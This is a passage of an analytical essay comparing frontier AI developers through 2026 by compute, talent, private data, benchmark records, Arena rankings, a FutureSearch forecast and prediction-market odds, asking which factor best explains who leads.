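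That count makes the race look more open than it was, because a company's new model often replaced its own older one. Between the release of o1 on 17 December 2024 and that of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the lead changed ten times, but six of those changes were from one OpenAI model to another. By the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI led for 500 of those 539 days. Google led for the other 39, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then with Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic came close on 5 February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released the same day, scored 0.3 points higher. Globaia, which counts only changes from one company to another, finds 12 since March 2023.

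Between GPT-4's release and June 2026, only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set records on the index. xAI came closest to joining them in July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 147.1, matching OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI had already set a slightly higher record with o3-pro.

Anthropic's return to the top in June 2026 is uncertain. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro is well within the margin of error, and one version of Epoch AI's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Fable 5 scored more than two points above the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's position came partly from the extra computing that the Pro version uses for each answer.

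OpenAI's long lead fits the compute view well, since OpenAI also had the most compute at the end of 2025. That lead is harder to reconcile with the hiring figures. By mid-2025, engineers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic eight times as often as in the other direction, yet OpenAI kept the record for most of the following year. If those departures hurt OpenAI's models, the effect took a long time to appear.

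### Inputs and results side by side

The table shows each developer's inputs and results. The compute figures come from Epoch AI and the staff figures from Zeki. The data ranks are one author's judgement, taken from *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast by the company FutureSearch from around the start of the year. The last column comes from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's rankings, which are based on users' votes.

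| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Rank for private data, early 2026 | Arrivals per departure | Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to June 2026 | Best place on Arena's overall board, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 3 | 5.7 (2025) | 161.3 (April) | Outside the top ten |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 155.1 (February) | 1 |
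| Anthropic | 1.19 | 5 | 22 (2025) | 161.0 (June) | 5 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 2 | 3 (2025) | 154.6 (April) | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4 | – | 148.9 (April) | Outside the top ten |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 149.7 (April) | Outside the top ten |

The five American developers make ten possible pairs. In nine of them, the company with more compute also had the higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The exception was Google and Anthropic, where Google had more chips but a lower score. FutureSearch ranked the companies for talent in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI. The company ranked higher for talent also had the higher score in nine pairs, all except Anthropic and OpenAI. The company with more private data had the higher score in only five pairs, as expected by chance.

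Compute and talent fit the developers' record equally well because the companies with the most chips are mostly the ones FutureSearch thinks have the best people. Five companies are far too few to separate the effects of the two. FutureSearch may also have rated a company's talent partly by how good its models were, which would make the talent ranking look more accurate than it is.

The result is nearly the opposite on Arena's overall board. OpenAI and SpaceXAI are both outside the top ten, so their order is unknown and nine pairs of developers remain. Ranking the developers by private data matches the board's order for seven of those pairs, while ranking them by compute and ranking them by talent each match five.

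I would give the Arena result much less weight. Arena's voters choose between two anonymous answers, so the ratings reflect taste as well as ability, and many of the differences are tiny. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is 20 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which under the standard rating formula means voters would choose Carbon about 53% of the time. The gap between Meta in fourth place and Anthropic in fifth is within the margin of error. On Arena's separate board for building web pages, where a bad answer is easier to spot, Anthropic holds the top three places and Meta has no model in the top ten.

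### Meta and SpaceXAI

For most of the period, Meta was the best counterexample to both the compute view and the data view. It had money and private data, but FutureSearch called its Llama 4 models "a bust". In 2025 it started spending on talent as well. Andrew Tulloch turned Meta down that summer but joined before the end of the year (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

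Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026, a level OpenAI had first passed four months earlier. By late November, Meta's newer model, Muse Wonder, was tied for third on Arena's overall board. In about a year, Meta went from a failed model to within months of the leaders, though it had no special reputation for benevolence.

Meta recovered by buying chips and researchers at the same time, so its recovery can't show which mattered more. Better management may also explain it, since people who have studied Meta's earlier failures blame dysfunction among its leaders. The case suggests that a company with enough money can get close to the leading developers, but there is no sign so far that money can put it ahead of them.

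SpaceXAI tried to catch up mainly by building data centres faster than anyone else, and at first this seemed to work. Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 about two years after Musk founded the company. But SpaceXAI may have used far more compute than it needed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 7.6 times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Epoch AI calls its estimates for both models speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for SpaceXAI to have been as efficient as OpenAI.

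Over the next nine months, SpaceXAI's best score rose by less than two points while the record rose by about eleven. Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April 2026, scored at a level OpenAI had passed eight months earlier. SpaceXAI did better in Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes. Grok 4.1 led it in November 2025, but Google released Gemini 3 and took the lead back in less than a day, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026).

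Someone who thinks compute is the deciding factor can point out that SpaceXAI had the least of the five companies by the end of 2025. It built one very large cluster quickly, but the others added more in total, and SpaceX has since rented capacity to Anthropic and Google. On this view, SpaceXAI is last because it has the fewest chips. But the cost of Grok 4 is hard to explain without some difference in methods, and FutureSearch ranked the company last for talent.

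SpaceX's purchase of Cursor will eventually test the data view as well. If records of programmers' work are as valuable as SpaceX hopes, Grok should improve at coding faster than its rivals. In late November, Grok 4.7 ranked 29th on Arena's web-page board. That is a poor start, but SpaceX agreed to the purchase only in June, and a developer needs time to turn new records into a better model.

### Google and Anthropic

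Google should have led according to both the compute view and the data view. It designs its own chips, owns more compute than anyone else, and has Search, YouTube and Gmail. But it held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index for only 39 days in a year and a half. In June 2026 its best score was six points behind OpenAI's, or about five months of progress at the usual rate, although the two companies had almost the same amount of compute.

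Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model had difficulty reaching the company's performance targets, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. FutureSearch had already noticed in early 2026 that Google seemed to make little use of coding agents in its own work, though FutureSearch's evidence was only anecdotal.

Since then Google has recovered. It released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At the end of the month its models held the top three places on Arena's overall board. Anthropic itself reported that Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Google did less well on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 the day before Carbon, and PYMNTS reported on 13 November that Fable 5.2 led the index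 with 65 points, so Carbon can have led for only a few days.

Google recovered despite its staff losses, but it had probably done much of the work on Gemini 4 before Shazeer and Jumper left in June. If its models fall behind again in 2027, the departures will be an obvious possible cause. If they don't, Google will have shown that a very large developer can replace almost anyone.

Compute may explain the recovery better. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing capacity of about 2 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count. That is more than OpenAI's entire capacity nine months earlier. Some of those chips go to Google's customers, including Anthropic, but Google decides how many to keep.

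Anthropic is the hardest case for the data view to explain. FutureSearch ranked it last for data and first for the quality of its models, and called this "pretty strong evidence that data matters less than people think". But FutureSearch mostly ranked large private stores of data, such as old emails and social-media posts, so the result is strong evidence only against the importance of those stores. Anthropic has been among the biggest buyers of training tasks, and it has its own records from programmers who use Claude. Supporters of the data view who care mainly about these kinds of data can cite Anthropic as evidence for their view.

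Anthropic's rise fits the talent and benevolence views better, since it had the best retention and hiring figures before its models reached the top. Its rise doesn't favor either of those two views over the other, because Anthropic says it attracts good researchers partly through its mission. Meta's recovery shows that pay can also attract researchers, but Anthropic seems better at keeping them.

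Focus could explain some of Anthropic's success even if neither view is right, because a company that attempts fewer things can match a larger rival on those things. Newcomer's *The AI 100* reports that Anthropic has given up on video models to save training compute for its main models. OpenAI worked on video for years before it shut down its main video product, Sora, and Google still makes video models. Anthropic has also concentrated on coding, which is useful for AI research and counts heavily in many rankings.

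Anthropic's compute has also been catching up with OpenAI's, so when the company drew level in June 2026, its compute shortfall was probably smaller than the December 2025 figures suggest. Compute still doesn't explain why Anthropic overtook Google, which had a third more.

### DeepSeek and the research start-ups

DeepSeek shows how much a developer can achieve with good methods and few chips. Its V4-Pro model scored 149.7 in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro used about a seventh as much training compute as GPT-5.

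Much of that saving came from progress that every developer could use. Estimates of how quickly shared methods improve range from about threefold to sixfold a year, which would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.2 to 3.6 over eight and a half months. DeepSeek needed 6.8 times less compute, so its own methods and whatever it learned from other companies' models would account for the remaining factor of two or three. That advantage is much smaller than the full 6.8-fold difference, and errors in the compute estimates could explain some of it.

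DeepSeek's V3.2 scored within half a point of SpaceXAI's Grok 4, which came out five months earlier, using less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Progress shared across developers can explain only a factor of about two. The rest of the gap probably reflects some mix of unusual efficiency at DeepSeek, waste at SpaceXAI, and an overestimate of Grok 4's compute, since that figure is speculative.

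None of this has brought DeepSeek close to first place. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released the day before V4-Pro, scored over eleven points higher. DeepSeek's record therefore fits a modest version of the compute view, in which a developer short of chips can follow at a distance but can't lead. It also supports the talent view to the extent that DeepSeek's researchers found methods that others had missed, but the accusations of distillation make it hard to know how much credit the researchers deserve.

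The most direct tests of the talent view are start-ups that began with little besides famous researchers. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion, before it had sold anything. In January 2026 three members of its founding team returned to OpenAI, and Kahn and Goldman report that at least two more researchers were leaving that same week.

A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Kahn and Goldman also suggest that the start-up's shares looked riskier than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were closer to a stock-market listing. Nvidia gives priority to its largest customers, so a small laboratory may struggle to get enough chips even when it can pay for them. If so, compute helps determine where talented people are willing to work. Kahn and Goldman note that DeepSeek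 and Moonshot built competitive models as young companies, but those companies don't compete for the same researchers.

Thinking Machines has since become a real competitor, though not a leading one. In late November, its Inkling 2 Small ranked 28th on Arena's web-page board, one place above Grok 4.7. The difference between the two is too small to be meaningful, but a start-up less than two years old had matched a company that owned hundreds of thousands of chips. The board's leader, Claude Fable 5.2, would still win about 74% of comparisons with Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines may also be aiming at a cheaper part of the market, since PYMNTS describes its November release as a lower-cost model.

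Safe Superintelligence can't yet count for or against the talent view. It still had no public product in November 2026, according to Newcomer, and Sutskever has said it might not release one until it has made a fundamental breakthrough. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it is far behind or has made progress it hasn't shown. Its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta, which is weak evidence against the benevolence view because few companies have tied themselves as closely to building AGI safely as Safe Superintelligence has, though we can't infer much about the rest of the staff from one departure.

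### A forecast that weighs the factors

FutureSearch ranked the five American developers on five factors and then picked the company it expected to be ahead at the end of 2026. It defined being ahead as having the best AI systems, "broadly construed". Talent and research automation count twice in the last column of the table.

| Developer | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average rank | Average with double weights |
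|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.29 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.14 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.57 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.71 |
| SpaceXAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.29 |

Google comes first if all five factors count equally. The author chose Anthropic, explaining that talent and research automation deserved more weight, but didn't say how much more. If both factors have a weight of w and the others have a weight of 1, the weighted average is

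average = (models + data + compute + w × talent + w × automation) / (3 + 2w)

If talent and automation each count w times as much as compute, Anthropic's ranks add up to 11 + 2w and Google's to 4 + 6w. The lower total wins, so Anthropic beats Google only if w is more than 1.75. FutureSearch gave talent and automation that much weight because it thought the race would come down to which company built the best feedback loop from AI models to AI research.

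The result depends just as much on the compute ranks, which now look doubtful. FutureSearch ranked xAI second and OpenAI fourth for compute. Epoch AI later estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the most compute of the five and SpaceXAI the least. With Epoch AI's compute ranks instead of FutureSearch's, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all average exactly 2.2. With double weights, Anthropic leads with 1.86, followed by OpenAI with 2.14 and Google with 2.43.

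The two rankings measure slightly different things. FutureSearch gave credit for owning chips and for planned growth, and marked OpenAI and Anthropic down for renting. Google's ownership could still become an advantage if chips run short. But a reasonable change to one column is enough to turn a clear lead into a three-way tie.

Rankings like this also ignore the size of the gaps between developers. OpenAI and Google were nearly level on compute, but the difference between them counts as much as a tenfold one would. The five factors also overlap. Anthropic's strength in coding probably helped it rank first on both models and research automation, and doubling the weight on research automation counts that strength again.

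By early December 2026 the forecast looks fairly good. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index in its most expensive setting, but thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that it ties with its rivals at 62 points one setting down. He also reports that most reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were negative, because the model solves very hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants. A week later, in *AI #197*, he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. But Google leads Arena's overall board, and OpenAI can reach a given score at a much lower price on many of the tests it published. FutureSearch gave no rule for settling the question, so supporters of any of the three developers could claim the win.

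FutureSearch's reasoning has held up unevenly. Its description of Meta as a dark horse now seems about right. FutureSearch also said xAI could pass Google in its ability to train large models, but SpaceX instead rented part of its computing capacity to rivals. The prediction that a compute shortage wouldn't slow Anthropic down much came true, partly because Anthropic avoided the worst of the shortage by buying expensive capacity at short notice.

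The rank for research automation may also be out of date. FutureSearch wasn't sure how much OpenAI's coding tools helped OpenAI's own research. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This makes it less likely that Anthropic is alone in automating its work, though heavy use doesn't prove that research is going faster.

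### What the betting markets expect

Expert opinion and market prices shifted several times in 2026, usually towards whichever developer had just released a strong model. In March, Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reported that there was no consensus on who was closest to AGI but that many analysts saw a slight advantage for Google DeepMind. One reason was that Gemini 3's Deep Think mode had scored about 45% on an earlier version of the ARC-AGI test.

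By July, traders on Polymarket, a betting site, overwhelmingly backed Anthropic to have the best model in 2026, according to OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*. Late that month, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed prices of 12 cents for Google, 9 for OpenAI, 3 for xAI and 2 for DeepSeek. A contract pays a dollar if its prediction comes true, so its price in cents is roughly the percentage chance traders give it. These prices left about 74% for Anthropic and all other developers. Hardly anyone was trading some of these contracts, which makes the prices less reliable.

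*AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that on 13 October Polymarket's odds for the best model at the end of that month were 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and under 1% for OpenAI. OpenAI's surprisingly low odds, six weeks after it launched GPT-6 Astra, make sense if traders expected Polymarket to settle the bet by Arena's user votes, as it usually has for bets of this kind. In that case, the odds reflect whose model traders expect voters to prefer at the end of the month, which is a very different question from who will reach AGI first.

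A contract on Kalshi, another exchange, has a narrower rule. It pays out on the company whose model has the highest coding average on the LiveBench website at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026, and later corrections don't count. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, and OpenAI's best model had 83.94. Traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance of finishing first. A panel of eight forecasters gave it 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%, 商傳媒 reported. Seven of the eight thought OpenAI might release a specialized coding model before the deadline. The traders seem to have given more weight than the panel to the current ranking and less to what companies might still release.

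Markets on AGI itself are rarer and involve less money. In April 2025 a question on Manifold, where people bet with play money, gave these chances for *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*

| Developer | Chance of being first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI or Microsoft | 31% |
| Google | 20% |
| Anthropic | 16% |
| xAI or another Musk company | 12% |
| Another company | 10% |
| A government or group of governments | 9% |
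| Meta | 1.2% |
| A university, non-profit or independent researcher | 0.9% |

The question closes at the end of 2029. If nobody has revealed human-level AGI by then, it resolves to whoever has made the most progress, so traders who expect AGI in the 2030s are betting on who will be ahead in 2029. The first public announcement is also what counts, which favours a company that publishes quickly over one that keeps its best model private.

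Around the end of 2025, traders on two other Manifold markets favoured Google DeepMind to develop AGI first, according to The Information. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11–15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. Brockman's ambiguous remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra show how hard such a contract can be to settle.
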